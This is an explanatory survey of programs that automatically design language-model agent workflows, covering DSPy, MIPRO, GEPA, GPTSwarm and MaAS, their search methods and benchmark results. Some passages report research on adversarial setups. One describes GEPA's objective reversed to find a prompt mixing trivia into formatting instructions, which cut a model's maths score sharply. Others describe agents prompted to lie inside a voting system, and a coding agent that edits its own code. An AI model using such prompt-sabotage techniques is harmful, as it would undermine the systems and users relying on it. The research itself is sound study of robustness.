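# Automated design and search of language-model agent workflows, 2024–2025

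## What is searched, by what, and against which score

A language model answers one prompt at a time. For harder tasks, engineers write a program, called a workflow, that calls the model several times with different instructions, passes answers from one call to the next, sometimes runs code, and returns a final result. People have mostly designed workflows by hand, through trial and error. Since 2024, researchers have also built programs that design them. Such a program proposes a workflow, runs it on benchmark questions with known answers, records the score, and uses the scores so far to choose or guide the next proposal. This is usually called automated design of agentic systems. An agentic system, or agent system, consists of the workflow, its prompts, its tools and the models it calls, which are scored as a whole.

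Judging these programs requires knowing how much optimization pressure they apply and which structures it favours, such as more or fewer calls, votes, reviewers or debates. Optimization pressure here means how far selection by score moves the chosen system away from what a language model would have written without it.

### A workflow of five calls

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) includes a sample question, in Japanese, from MGSM, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems in several languages. The task is to find the total number of pets in a neighbourhood with 60 dogs, two cats for every dog, and 12 fewer rabbits than dogs and cats combined. There are 120 cats and 168 rabbits, so the total is 348 pets.

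A small workflow for such questions could make five calls to the same model. The first three each get the question and an instruction to reason step by step. Suppose two of them return 348, and the other stops a step early and returns the number of rabbits, 168. A fourth call gets the question and all three solutions, and writes a review pointing out errors. A fifth gets the question, the solutions and the review, and picks one answer.

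A workflow like this can be written as a short piece of Python. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) stores each workflow as two files, one for the order of the calls and one for the prompts. Workflows can also branch. *AFLOW* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for programming tasks. The model writes three solutions, another call picks one, and the program tests it. A further call attempts a repair only if the test fails.

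A search could change nearly everything in the five-call example. It could limit the reviewer's prompt to checking the arithmetic, or give the third solver the first two solutions as input. The second change alters the topology, which is the set of calls and the outputs each one reads. If each call can read only the outputs of earlier calls, the five calls have ten possible links and therefore 2^10 = 1,024 possible topologies, even with the prompts and the number of calls fixed.

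### Search space, search algorithm, evaluation function

Hu and colleagues divide every method of this kind into three parts.

The search space is the set of agent systems that the method can produce, so it limits what a search can find. PromptBreeder, an earlier system that Hu and colleagues use as their example, rewrites only prompts. Given the five-call workflow, it could reword the reviewer's instructions but could not remove the reviewer. Hu and colleagues instead search over code, arguing that a general programming language can in theory express any agent system.

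In practice a code space is narrower than that. Their meta agent (the language model that proposes or edits the systems) fills in a single function inside an existing framework of under 100 lines. *WirelessAgent++* (2026), which applies automated design to wireless networks, admits only programs built from a given list of tools and operators, typically 10 to 50 lines long. An operator is a predefined block of calls, such as "review and revise" or "take a vote". Operators shorten the search because the meta agent doesn't have to write these blocks from scratch, but this also means people have already designed some of the structure.

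The search algorithm determines which design to try next. It might use reinforcement learning to adjust the probability of each link, or it might show a meta agent the archive of earlier designs and their scores and ask for another design. Any such algorithm has to split its budget between refining the best design so far and trying something unlike it. Novelty can also guide the search alongside score. Hu and colleagues, for example, prompt their meta agent to maximize performance by proposing "interestingly new agents".

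The evaluation function scores a candidate system, usually by the share of questions it answers correctly. Hu and colleagues note that the score could also cover cost, speed or safety, though their experiments optimized performance alone. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of the field by Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), defines the general objective as task quality minus λ times cost, where λ is the weight given to cost. When λ is zero, a system that makes fifty model calls outranks one that makes five if it answers just one more question correctly.

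Zhang and colleagues put the problem into one line:

`W* = argmax G(W, T), over all W in S`

- `T` is the task, in practice a collection of questions with reference answers.
- `S` is the search space.
- `W` is one candidate workflow from that space.
- `G` is the evaluation function. It takes a workflow and a task and returns a score.
- `argmax` picks out the workflow with the highest score (and not the score itself).
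- `W*` is that workflow.

This line defines only the goal, so Zhang and colleagues add the search algorithm separately as `W = A(S, G, T)`. Given a space `S`, a score `G` and a task `T`, the algorithm `A` returns a workflow `W`, which is not guaranteed to be `W*`. Meta Agent Search, the algorithm of Hu and colleagues, ran for 25 or 30 rounds depending on the benchmark, and AFlow, the method of Zhang and colleagues, ran for 20. Their search spaces are practically endless, so each returns the best of the candidates it tried.

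No one observes `G` exactly, either. *WirelessAgent++* writes it as an expected score, which is the average over questions of the score a workflow gets when its output is compared with the reference answer. A rollout is one run of an agent system on one task. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two rollouts of the same workflow on the same question can differ, and a score from one pass through the questions is noisy. AFlow therefore runs each candidate five times and takes the mean, while *WirelessAgent++* takes the median of several runs.

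Some methods build or select a new workflow for each question as it arrives, instead of returning a single workflow for all questions. Yue and colleagues call these methods dynamic and the others static. For a dynamic method, the score measures the rule that produces the workflows.

### Frozen models, held-back questions and a single score

In most of this work, the search does not change the weights of the models inside the workflow. Meta Agent Search used GPT-4o as the meta agent that designed workflows and, to save money, GPT-3.5 inside them. AFlow used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the meta agent and ran the workflows on several models, among them GPT-4o mini. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. Hu and colleagues point out that a search of this kind needs only paid access to a model over the internet, not expensive hardware, and that it produces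 code people can read. With the weights frozen, improvements can come only from asking the model differently, combining several of its outputs, or giving it a tool. Rearranging the calls won't supply a fact that the models don't know and no tool can look up.

Researchers split the benchmark questions into a validation set, whose scores steer the search, and a test set, which is used only for the final measurement. They keep the test set separate because a search that tries thirty workflows on the same questions and keeps the top scorer selects partly for luck. The winner's validation score therefore tends to overstate how good it is, an effect called selection optimism.

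The validation sets are often small. For ARC, a benchmark of visual grid puzzles, Hu and colleagues used 20 questions for validation and 60 for testing. With 20 questions, one extra correct answer in a single pass raises the score by five percentage points, which is why the repeated runs matter. They used 32 validation and 166 test questions for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 128 and 800 for their three other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues split each dataset randomly, with 20% for validation and 80% for testing.

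The test set is also not always kept separate from selection. On ARC, Hu and colleagues ran every discovered agent on the test set and used test accuracy to choose three agents to try with other models. The original test scores of those three agents therefore no longer provide an independent check.

The whole system gets a single score, and the individual calls get none, because benchmarks lack reference answers for the intermediate steps. MGSM has a reference answer for the number of pets in a word problem, but not for a review of three solutions. *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) defines the loss, a number that is lower for better results, as a function of only the user's question and the system's final response.

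Suppose the five-call workflow returns 168 and scores zero. The solver that stopped early made the error, but the reviewer may have missed it, or the reviewer may have caught it and the last call ignored the review. The score is zero either way. A correct answer wouldn't show whether the review helped either, since two solvers had it from the start. A call's value also depends on the other calls. For example, a third solver adds nothing if the final call always takes the first solution. Measuring what the reviewer contributes requires removing it and rerunning the whole evaluation, and the same is true of every other part.

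This is the problem of credit assignment, which a June 2026 survey, also titled *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, treats as one of the field's two structural tensions. Some methods reduce the problem by providing more than a score. AFlow's meta agent also sees logs of the workflow's predictions and the correct answers. Meta Agent Search used only the numerical results, and Hu and colleagues say of their own method that this "misses a lot of information". The problem can also let useless parts survive, because removing a reviewer that neither helps nor harms doesn't improve the score unless cost counts too.

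### From neural architecture search to self-editing agents

The idea comes from neural architecture search, in which a program tries many neural network layouts and keeps those that perform best; Hu and colleagues modelled their formulation on it. For language models, the first targets were prompts. *DSPy* (2023) let programmers declare the steps of a pipeline and had a compiler write the prompts. In February 2024, *GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described agents as graphs and optimized the links between them. Meta Agent Search extended the search to code that August, and AFlow followed in October with a tree search over code. Several other approaches followed in 2025. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) introduced MASS, which alternates between optimizing topology and prompts, using MIPRO to tune the prompts' instructions and worked examples together. GEPA rewrites prompts after a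 model reflects on what went wrong in earlier runs. MaAS learns a probability distribution over architectures and samples one for each question, while ScoreFlow trains the model that writes the workflows. Hu and colleagues had remarked in 2024 that a meta agent is itself an agent, so a search could improve it too. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from an overlapping group of researchers, pursued this idea with a coding agent that edits its own code. By March 2026, Yue and colleagues had listed 39 papers that directly optimize workflows.

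Researchers don't always agree on how to classify these methods. Hu et al. count DSPy among the methods that learn more than prompts, because it can search over combinations of possible nodes, whereas Zhang et al. and Yue et al. treat it as tuning inside a fixed pipeline. Yue et al. list AFlow as changing only the graph, but Zhang et al. define its search space to include the prompts. For GPTSwarm, Zhuge et al. describe one optimizer for prompts and another for links, but *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses the released code, describes a method that learns only the link probabilities. These differences matter when comparing methods, because a gain credited to "better structure" may have come from better prompts.

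| Method | What the search may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DSPy (2023), with optimizers such as MIPRO | Prompts: instructions and worked examples | The pipeline that the programmer wrote |
| GEPA (2025) | Prompts | The pipeline |
| GPTSwarm (2024) | Connections; in the paper's account also prompts | The set of calls and the models behind them |
| MASS (2025) | Prompts and connections, in alternating stages | The kinds of building block on offer; the models |
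| MaAS (2025) | Connections: which operators run, and in what arrangement, for each question | The weights of the models that the workflow calls |
| Meta Agent Search (2024) | Workflow code, including prompts, connections and use of tools | The surrounding framework; the meta agent; the models |
| AFlow (2024) | Workflow code and prompts | The model, temperature (randomness setting) and output format of each call; the list of operators |
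| ScoreFlow (2025) | The designer's weights, and through them the workflow written for each question | The weights of the models that run the workflow |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own code, including its prompts and tools | The language model's weights; the rule for choosing which archived agent to modify next |

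## Tuning the prompts of a fixed pipeline: DSPy, MIPRO and GEPA

In the narrowest kind of search, a person sets the pipeline's calls and their order, and the program changes only the instructions and worked examples (or demonstrations) of good inputs and outputs that each call receives. Even this space is practically endless, since an instruction can be any string, and the problem of credit assignment remains.

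### DSPy: examples from runs that scored well

In DSPy, the programmer declares each language-model call with a signature that names its inputs and outputs. `question -> answer` is a complete signature, and `context, question -> search_query` declares a call that generates search queries. DSPy turns the field names into a prompt. A module applies a prompting technique to the signature. `Predict` requests the output directly, while `ChainOfThought` has the model write out its reasoning first. Ordinary Python code connects the modules. Each module also holds a list of demonstrations, which starts out empty, and compiling a program mostly means filling these lists.

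A simple compiler called BootstrapFewShot runs the pipeline on some training questions and records each module's input and output. If the final answer passes the metric, the compiler saves each module's record as a possible demonstration for that module. Otherwise, it discards the run. A variant tries random sets of the saved demonstrations and keeps the set with the highest validation score. The programmer supplies only questions and final answers, because the successful runs provide examples for intermediate steps such as writing queries.

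This is a crude way of assigning credit, because every step of a successful run counts as good. If the model already knew the answer and ignored its search results, a useless query would still become an example.

*DSPy* reports results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using 200 questions for training and 300 for development. A pipeline that asked GPT-3.5 directly for the answer got 25.2% of the test questions right, and 61.7% after two rounds of bootstrapping. The bootstrapped examples included reasoning even though the signature had no field for it. The metric checked only the last number in the output, so a run could pass and become an example if the model reasoned inside the answer field. With the `ChainOfThought` module, bootstrapped examples reached 72.9%, about the same as the 72.4% reached with human-written reasoning.

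### MIPRO: choosing among combinations

DSPy's first optimizers could not rewrite the instructions of a pipeline with several language-model calls. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced an optimizer that can, MIPRO, in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. MIPRO writes candidate prompt text and chooses among the candidates in separate steps.

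MIPRO first bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for each module, as DSPy does. A proposer model then writes several candidate instructions per module, based on a summary of the dataset, a summary of the pipeline's code and some of the successful runs. MIPRO adds no more candidates after that and only has to choose one instruction and one set of demonstrations for each module. With 18 of each per module, a two-module pipeline has 18^4 = 104,976 combinations.

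MIPRO can't try every combination, so it uses a statistical model called a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator to choose which to try next. The model estimates which choices appear more often in high-scoring combinations than in low-scoring ones. Each trial tests a combination on a small random batch of training questions. Periodically, MIPRO runs the combination with the highest average score so far on the full training set. At the end, it returns the combination that scored best on the full set.

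MIPRO therefore assigns credit statistically. If pipelines containing a certain query-writing instruction tend to score well whatever else changes, the estimator gives that instruction a higher rating. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also tried changing one module at a time, which gives clearer evidence about each, but found it no more effective and much slower. MIPRO's weakness is that it chooses from a fixed list of instructions. It avoids instructions that score poorly, but it doesn't give the proposer information about what went wrong that could be used to write better ones.

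The MIPRO experiments used GPT-3.5 to write the instructions and Llama-3-8B to run the pipelines, with five runs per method. MIPRO raised accuracy from 36.1% to 46.4% on HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia articles, and recall from 25.3% to 39.0% on HoVer, which requires finding all the articles needed to check a claim. Nearly all of the HotPotQA gain came from the demonstrations, which reached 46.2% on their own, while instructions alone reached 39.3% at best. GPT-4o supplied the demonstrations for HoVer, so part of that gain may come from a stronger model's examples. Instructions mattered more on a version of HotPotQA in which the required answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. Instructions alone scored 14.6% on this version, demonstrations alone 10.4%, and both together 23.3%.

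MIPRO had the highest average on five of the seven tasks. On iris flower classification, one of the other two, it scored 98.4% on the questions used to guide the search and 88.6% on the test set. The first score was considerably inflated because the search selected prompts that did well on those questions.

### GEPA: rewriting a prompt after a failure

Besides a score of zero, a failed run leaves a record of the queries, the retrieved documents, the model's reasoning and perhaps an error message. A language model can use this record to suggest what to fix. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR in 2026, introduces an optimizer built on this idea. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto.

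Take a two-stage pipeline for questions like those in HotPotQA. The program first searches Wikipedia with the user's question and summarizes what it finds. One call then writes a second search query from the question and the summary, and another call answers from the documents. Suppose a question asks for the population of the whole Madeira archipelago, and the first search has found only a small parish there. One step of GEPA would go like this:

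1. GEPA draws a parent from its pool of candidates. A candidate is a full set of prompts for the pipeline, and here GEPA draws the seed, whose query-writing prompt just tells the model to produce a query from the question and the summary.
2. It picks one module to rewrite, taking the modules in turn. This time it is the query writer.
3. It runs the seed on three training questions. On the Madeira question the new query merely rephrases the original one, the search misses the right article and the answer is wrong. A feedback function adds a note listing the relevant documents that the pipeline has still not retrieved. The three runs average 0.5.
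4. A second language model, the reflection model, receives the current prompt, the records of the runs, the scores and the notes. It writes a new prompt, which tells the query writer to look for the wider region or related entity that the summary hints at.
5. GEPA reruns the same three questions with this prompt and leaves everything else unchanged. The average rises to 0.8, so the new candidate joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set. Without a rise, GEPA would have discarded it.

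The numbers are invented, but the advice appears in the prompt that GEPA evolved for GPT-4.1 mini, with Madeira as one of the examples.

The validation scores decide which candidates can become parents. Here is a made-up pool with four validation questions, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Candidate | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.2 | **0.9** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1/4 |
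| A | **1.0** | 0.2 | 0.2 | **1.0** | 0.60 | 1/2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | **1.0** | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| New | 0.4 | 0.3 | **1.0** | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1/4 |

For each question, GEPA marks every candidate that achieved the top score. C and the new candidate tie on Q3, but the new one scores higher on Q1 and Q4 and at least as high on every other question, so GEPA drops C as a possible parent. It then picks a parent at random from the remaining candidates, weighting each by the number of questions on which it has the top score. The seed has the worst average in the table but stays in the pool because no other candidate scores as high on Q2.

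B is an odd case. It has the best average and can't be a parent, because it leads on no single question. But it stays in the pool, and if the budget ran out now GEPA would return B, since the final choice goes by average. (With scores of only 0 or 1 this can't happen, because every correct answer ties for the top score.)

The rule is meant to keep the search from using its whole budget on one early success. Agrawal and colleagues tested it on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA's rule gained 12.4 points over the untuned pipeline, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the candidate with the best average score and 5.1 for keeping a shortlist of the top four.

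The method assigns credit to the query writer in two ways. The reflection model guesses from the records which step failed, and the rerun tests that guess, since only one prompt has changed. The test is weak because it uses only three questions. Guessing is also easier here than on many tasks, because HotPotQA includes labels for the relevant documents, and the feedback function uses them to give feedback on each search separately.

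### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The headline comparison is with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each question, compares their scores and shifts the model's weights towards the better ones. Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts per task. They capped GEPA at roughly what MIPROv2, a newer version of MIPRO, used on the same task. These are the test scores with Qwen3 8B:

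| Task | Untuned | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Rollouts for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (obeying exact output constraints) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an untrusted model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
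| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scores about six points higher than GRPO on average and 19 points higher on HotPotQA. It scores six points lower on AIME-2025, though that gap is about two problems out of 30 (each run five times).

Agrawal and colleagues also claim up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, but the whole run used 3,593. Over whole runs, GEPA used 3.4 to 13 times fewer rollouts. It uses most of its rollouts to score candidates on the validation set. Only 79 to 737 rollouts per task provided input to the reflection model before GEPA found its best prompts.

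The experiment supports the claim that, with a few thousand rollouts and informative feedback, rewriting prompts improved a small 2025 model more than this reinforcement learning did. It doesn't show that rewriting prompts beats training weights in general. GRPO's runs look weak, since after 24,000 rollouts the score had risen one point on HotPotQA and fallen one on IFBench. Better tuning might have helped, though Agrawal and colleagues did try several settings by hand. For most of the comparison they trained only a small set of added weights, but training all the weights on a two-search version of HoVer left a similar gap. GEPA also learned from text that named the missing documents, whereas GRPO received a number. The two approaches can be used together, and *P^2O* (2026) combines GEPA with weight training.

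On GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights the researchers could not train with GRPO, GEPA gained 12.2 points over the untuned pipelines and MIPROv2 gained 5.6. The GEPA runs for all six tasks cost $86. Prompts that GEPA had tuned on Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 mini's results by 9.0 points when used unchanged. Much of their content is therefore about the task rather than one model's quirks.

GEPA writes only instructions and does not search separately over demonstrations, yet it outperforms MIPROv2. This reverses the 2024 finding that most of the improvement comes from demonstrations. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to newer models being better at following instructions and reflecting on mistakes.

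GEPA's optional Merge step combines two candidates that descend from the same ancestor and have improved different modules. It helped GPT-4.1 mini slightly but cut Qwen3 8B's IFBench score from 38.6 to 28.2. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) compared over 2,200 candidates on five tasks with the same two models and found that reflection gained more per step than merging on every task.

### Later tests on newer models

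In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 test problems from MATH-500, GEPA raised Qwen's accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek's from 85.2% to 90.8%. It gained nothing on HotPotQA. With Qwen it returned the seed prompt, and with DeepSeek it chose a prompt that scored 1.3 points higher than the seed on 100 validation questions but 0.8 points lower on the test set, a difference within the noise. In their simulation, picking the best of nine prompts that were no better than the seed typically showed a gain of 2.6 points by luck.

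This doesn't quite contradict the 2025 result. In Giummarra and colleagues' version of HotPotQA, the relevant paragraphs came with the question, mixed in with eight irrelevant ones, so no model call had to write a search query. The 2025 prompt gave advice on writing such queries.

Prompt tuning can raise scores by improving a poor starting prompt or by fixing the format of the answers. Giummarra and colleagues started from a one-line prompt because, in a pilot with a carefully hand-written one, neither GEPA nor a rival optimizer found any improvement. DeepSeek's gain on MATH-500 in their study came mostly from answers that were complete and in a format the scorer could read, rather than from better mathematics, although Qwen did get more answers right. Agrawal and colleagues showed how much format can affect a score when they reversed GEPA's objective to search for harmful prompts. One prompt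 they found mixed trivia about honey and the Nile into the formatting instructions. It lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

GEPA's prompts can also fill up with notes on the training tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a test on command-line tasks with GPT-5.5 as the reflection model, the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one batch of tasks and 195 after another. The added text consisted of named lessons about individual tasks, and the prompt from the first batch hurt performance on the second. GEPA may encourage this because its standard request to the reflection model is to include all niche, domain-specific facts in the instructions. However, *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* reran GEPA with a cap on the reflection model's output and concluded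 that the extra length can carry useful information, at least for instruction-heavy tasks.

Later work has also tried to reduce the amount of validation. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) cut full validation passes from GEPA's 30 to 20, and its variants came out ahead in seven of ten model-dataset pairs.

### Use in production

Companies have taken up these optimizers, often for single judging tasks rather than long pipelines. Dropbox's *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* describes a model that rates how relevant search results are. Engineers had tuned its prompt by hand, but quality levelled off early, and every change of model risked breaking cases that had worked. They used DSPy to re-tune the prompt for each model. According to the GEPA project's list of use cases, this cut the judge's error by 45%. Decagon's *optimizing gepa for production* covers a model that supervises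 conversations and returns structured judgments. After more than 19 experiments, Decagon warns that GEPA's effectiveness depends heavily on its configuration.

The savings that the tools' makers advertise need more caution. According to DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, Shopify made one task about 75 times cheaper and twice as reliable, but another DSPy page that links to the same talk gives a cost reduction of about 550 times. Shopify also moved from GPT-5 to a small Qwen model, according to the first page, and much of the saving must come from that. Tuning presumably made the small model good enough.

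### What a fixed structure rules out

Rewording prompts can imitate some changes of structure. An optimizer could tell the final call in a workflow to ignore the reviewer, which in effect removes the reviewer, though the reviewer call still runs and adds to the cost. The GSM8K pipeline that reasoned inside its answer field is another example. Rewording can't add a call, or give a call information that the pipeline never sends it.

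In the HotPotQA experiments in *DSPy*, the pipeline's design limited what prompt tuning could improve. One pipeline searched once, using the user's question as the query, and then answered. With GPT-3.5, bootstrapped examples raised its accuracy on the development questions from 36.4% to 42.3%. The rate at which it retrieved both relevant passages stayed at 36.0%, because no prompt affected the search. A second pipeline, which a person had to design and write, let the model write its own queries over two rounds of searching. Bootstrapping raised this pipeline's retrieval rate from 38.3% to 47.0% and its answer accuracy from 36.9% to 48.7%.

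DSPy does offer one structural change: it can run several tuned copies of a program and take a vote on their answers. On GSM8K this raised the `ChainOfThought` pipeline's score from 72.9% to 81.6%, higher than any rewording of its prompt achieved in that experiment. Here too, the programmer decides whether to apply the change.

GEPA's loop can rewrite text other than prompts, including code. The GEPA project claims that an agent for the ARC-AGI puzzles went from 32% to 89% when the search could also change the agent's architecture. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) applied GEPA to the entire program around a coding agent, and the winning version included changes to how the agent ran shell commands. But code breaks more easily than instructions do. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* let GEPA edit code as well as prompts, and the search produced no valid candidates in the first batch of tasks.

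## Learning which agents to connect: GPTSwarm, MaAS and MASS

Other searches change the workflow structure that prompt tuning leaves fixed. Even a small system has too many possible graphs to try, so GPTSwarm, MaAS and MASS assign probabilities to the parts of a workflow, sample workflows using those probabilities, and use the workflows' scores to decide which parts to favour.

### GPTSwarm: a probability for every link

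GPTSwarm, presented at ICML 2024, starts from ready-made agents, each a small graph of operations such as a model call or a web search. It keeps the edges inside each agent fixed and searches only over which agents pass their output to which others. A final node combines the answers, for instance by majority vote. Only graphs without loops can run, because in a loop two calls would each wait for the other's output.

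Every candidate edge has its own probability θ. To sample a graph, the program goes through the edges in order, skips any that would close a loop, and includes each of the others with probability θ. It then runs the graph on a question and scores the answer. The search looks for the probabilities that maximize the average score of the sampled graphs.

Ordinary calculus can't find them, because the score depends on text that a language model writes. Zhuge and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning rule from 1992 that needs only the scores:

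`∇θ E[u(G)] ≈ (1/M) Σ u(Gᵢ) ∇θ log p_θ(Gᵢ)`

The left side is the direction in which to change the probabilities to raise the expected score `u(G)` of a sampled graph `G`. The right side estimates that direction from `M` sampled graphs. For each graph `Gᵢ`, the gradient of `log p_θ(Gᵢ)` is the change that would make that graph more likely. The rule multiplies each gradient by its graph's score and averages the results, so graphs with higher scores get more weight.

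According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, every edge in the released code starts with a probability of 0.5. The program stores each probability θ as a logit, a number `x` such that θ = 1/(1 + e^−x), which keeps θ between 0 and 1 for any `x`. The gradient with respect to `x` is 1 − θ if the sampled graph contains the edge and −θ if it doesn't.

A hypothetical system has two agents, one truthful and one that always lies. Each agent has one candidate edge to the final vote, with a starting logit of 0. The program samples four graphs, which happen to cover all combinations of the edges, and scores each graph 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

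| Edges in the graph | Score | Score × gradient, truthful agent | Score × gradient, liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful agent only | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both (a tie, broken the wrong way) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Liar only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.125 | −0.125 |

With a learning rate of 1, the logits become 0.125 and −0.125, and the probabilities 0.531 and 0.469. The liar's edge becomes less likely because it was missing from the one graph that succeeded.

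If the tie had broken the right way, the graph with both edges would also have scored 1. The truthful agent's probability would then have risen to 0.562 and the liar's would have stayed at 0.5. An edge gets credit whenever a graph containing it succeeds, whether or not the edge helped, so it takes many samples to separate the useful edges from the rest.

A graph that scores 0 adds nothing to the update, so a batch of such graphs leaves the edge probabilities unchanged. In one experiment, Zhuge and colleagues subtracted 0.4 from every score, so that graphs scoring below 0.4 made their own edges less likely. The subtraction makes the estimated update less noisy without changing its average direction.

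### Does the search cut off the liars?

Zhuge and colleagues ran a full-sized version of this example on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. They mixed equal numbers of truthful and adversarial agents, from one to seven of each, all running on GPT-4-Turbo. They prompted the adversarial agents to answer with a lie. A majority vote decided the final answer, with no further model call that might catch the lies.

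The search had 36 candidate edges for six agents and 196 for fourteen. Those counts match one edge in each direction between every pair of agents, plus one from each agent to the vote, so the search could apparently exclude a lying agent's vote. It ran for 200 rounds, sampling four graphs per round and testing each graph on one question.

With three truthful and three adversarial agents, GPTSwarm's optimized system answered 83.0% of 153 test questions correctly, compared with 57.5% for an ordinary debate among the same mix of agents. DyLAN, an earlier method that scores the agents and removes the weakest, averaged 83.7%, or one question more, but its optimization cost $106, compared with $5 for GPTSwarm.

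The search clearly stopped the liars from deciding the vote, but it is less certain that it disconnected them. The direct evidence is a before-and-after drawing of one system with two truthful and two lying agents, in which Zhuge and colleagues left out the agents that had lost their connections. They don't count how many liars lost their links across the experiments. A recovered score doesn't show that every liar was disconnected, because three truthful agents who agree can outvote the liars once a single liar is gone.

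The test is also easier than most real cases, because the lying agents answered every question wrong and each answer could be checked against a reference. An agent that was wrong only about chemistry would be much harder to detect in 800 sampled runs.

The truthful agents all had the same prompt, so even a perfect search could do little better here than one truthful agent working alone. Zhuge and colleagues therefore tried seven agents with different roles, such as botanist or sommelier. The optimized system beat the single agent by an average of 2.1 ± 1.1 points over five training runs.

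### Better links or just more of them?

Another experiment joined three existing prompting methods in one graph to solve small crosswords with GPT-3.5. Tree of Thought branches over partial solutions, Reflexion revises a solution after a critique, and chain of thought works through the problem in steps. Ten rounds of learning raised the share of correct words from 46.5% to 57.5%.

The gain could have come from having more links, regardless of which agents they connected. A denser graph does more computation, and the score counted only the best of all the solutions that a graph returned. Zhuge and colleagues checked this with random graphs that had about as many edges as the learned ones. The random graphs scored 51.0%, which is 6.5 points lower than the learned graphs. That gap is roughly one standard error, so it is weak evidence that the choice of links mattered. The search and the evaluation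 also used the same 20 puzzles, so the experiment doesn't measure performance on new puzzles.

Adding worked examples to the prompts after the links had settled raised the score again, from 57.5% to 66.8%. Prompt tuning thus added nearly as much as learning the links had. (Zhuge and colleagues also report scores on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that need web browsing and file reading, but they assembled those systems by hand and optimized nothing.)

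*Multi-Agent Design*, the 2025 paper that introduced MASS, reported a rerun of GPTSwarm on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. With the smaller model, Flash, GPTSwarm scored 61.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 73.0% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks. A single agent reasoning step by step scored 66.7% and 75.7%. With the larger model, Pro, GPTSwarm was 4.3 points ahead of the single agent on MATH and 1.7 behind on HumanEval. *Multi-Agent Design* concludes that GPTSwarm is better at saving money by removing connections from a fully connected graph than at raising accuracy. That conclusion comes from the developers of a competing method, but it agrees with the crossword result.

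### MaAS: a new workflow for each question

GPTSwarm learns one set of probabilities and uses it for every question, from an easy sum to a problem in abstract algebra. *Adaptive Orchestration of Modular Generative Information Access Systems* (2025) criticizes GPTSwarm because the result can't adapt to different users and queries.

*Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (MaAS; Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025, not the AFlow team) makes the probabilities depend on the question. The term "supernet" comes from neural architecture search, where it means a large network that contains all the candidate networks. The supernet in MaAS has four layers, and each offers the same operators, including direct answering, chain of thought, debate between several agents, and ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool use.

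A small neural network, the controller, builds the workflow layer by layer:

1. It reads a numerical summary of the question and of the operators it has already chosen, and gives every operator on the list a score.
2. It adds operators to the layer, starting with the highest score, until their scores together exceed 0.3. One clear favourite fills the layer alone, while several middling candidates can share it.
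3. It moves to the next layer and repeats the process, up to the fourth.

The list includes an early-exit operator, which ends the workflow when chosen. On Zhang and colleagues' two easy example questions, the controller chose to exit at the second layer, with probabilities of 0.37 and 0.47. It built deeper workflows for two harder questions.

Training adjusts the probabilities to maximize the expected score minus a weighted cost:

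`max E[ U(G; q, a) − λ · C(G; q) ]`

`U` is the score of workflow `G` on question `q` with reference answer `a`, and `C` is the workflow's cost, measured in tokens, the word fragments that model providers charge for. The average is over the training questions and the workflows that the controller samples for them. Zhang and colleagues set λ between 0.001 and 0.01.

For each training question, MaAS samples four workflows and weights each by its share of their total score minus λ times its share of their total cost. The update makes workflows with higher weights more likely. Suppose two workflows answer correctly at costs of 1 and 3 cents, and two answer wrongly at 2 cents each. With λ at 0.01, the correct ones get weights of 0.49875 and 0.49625, and the wrong ones get −0.0025. Correctness therefore changes the weights far more than cost does, and cost mainly affects the ranking of workflows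 that both succeed.

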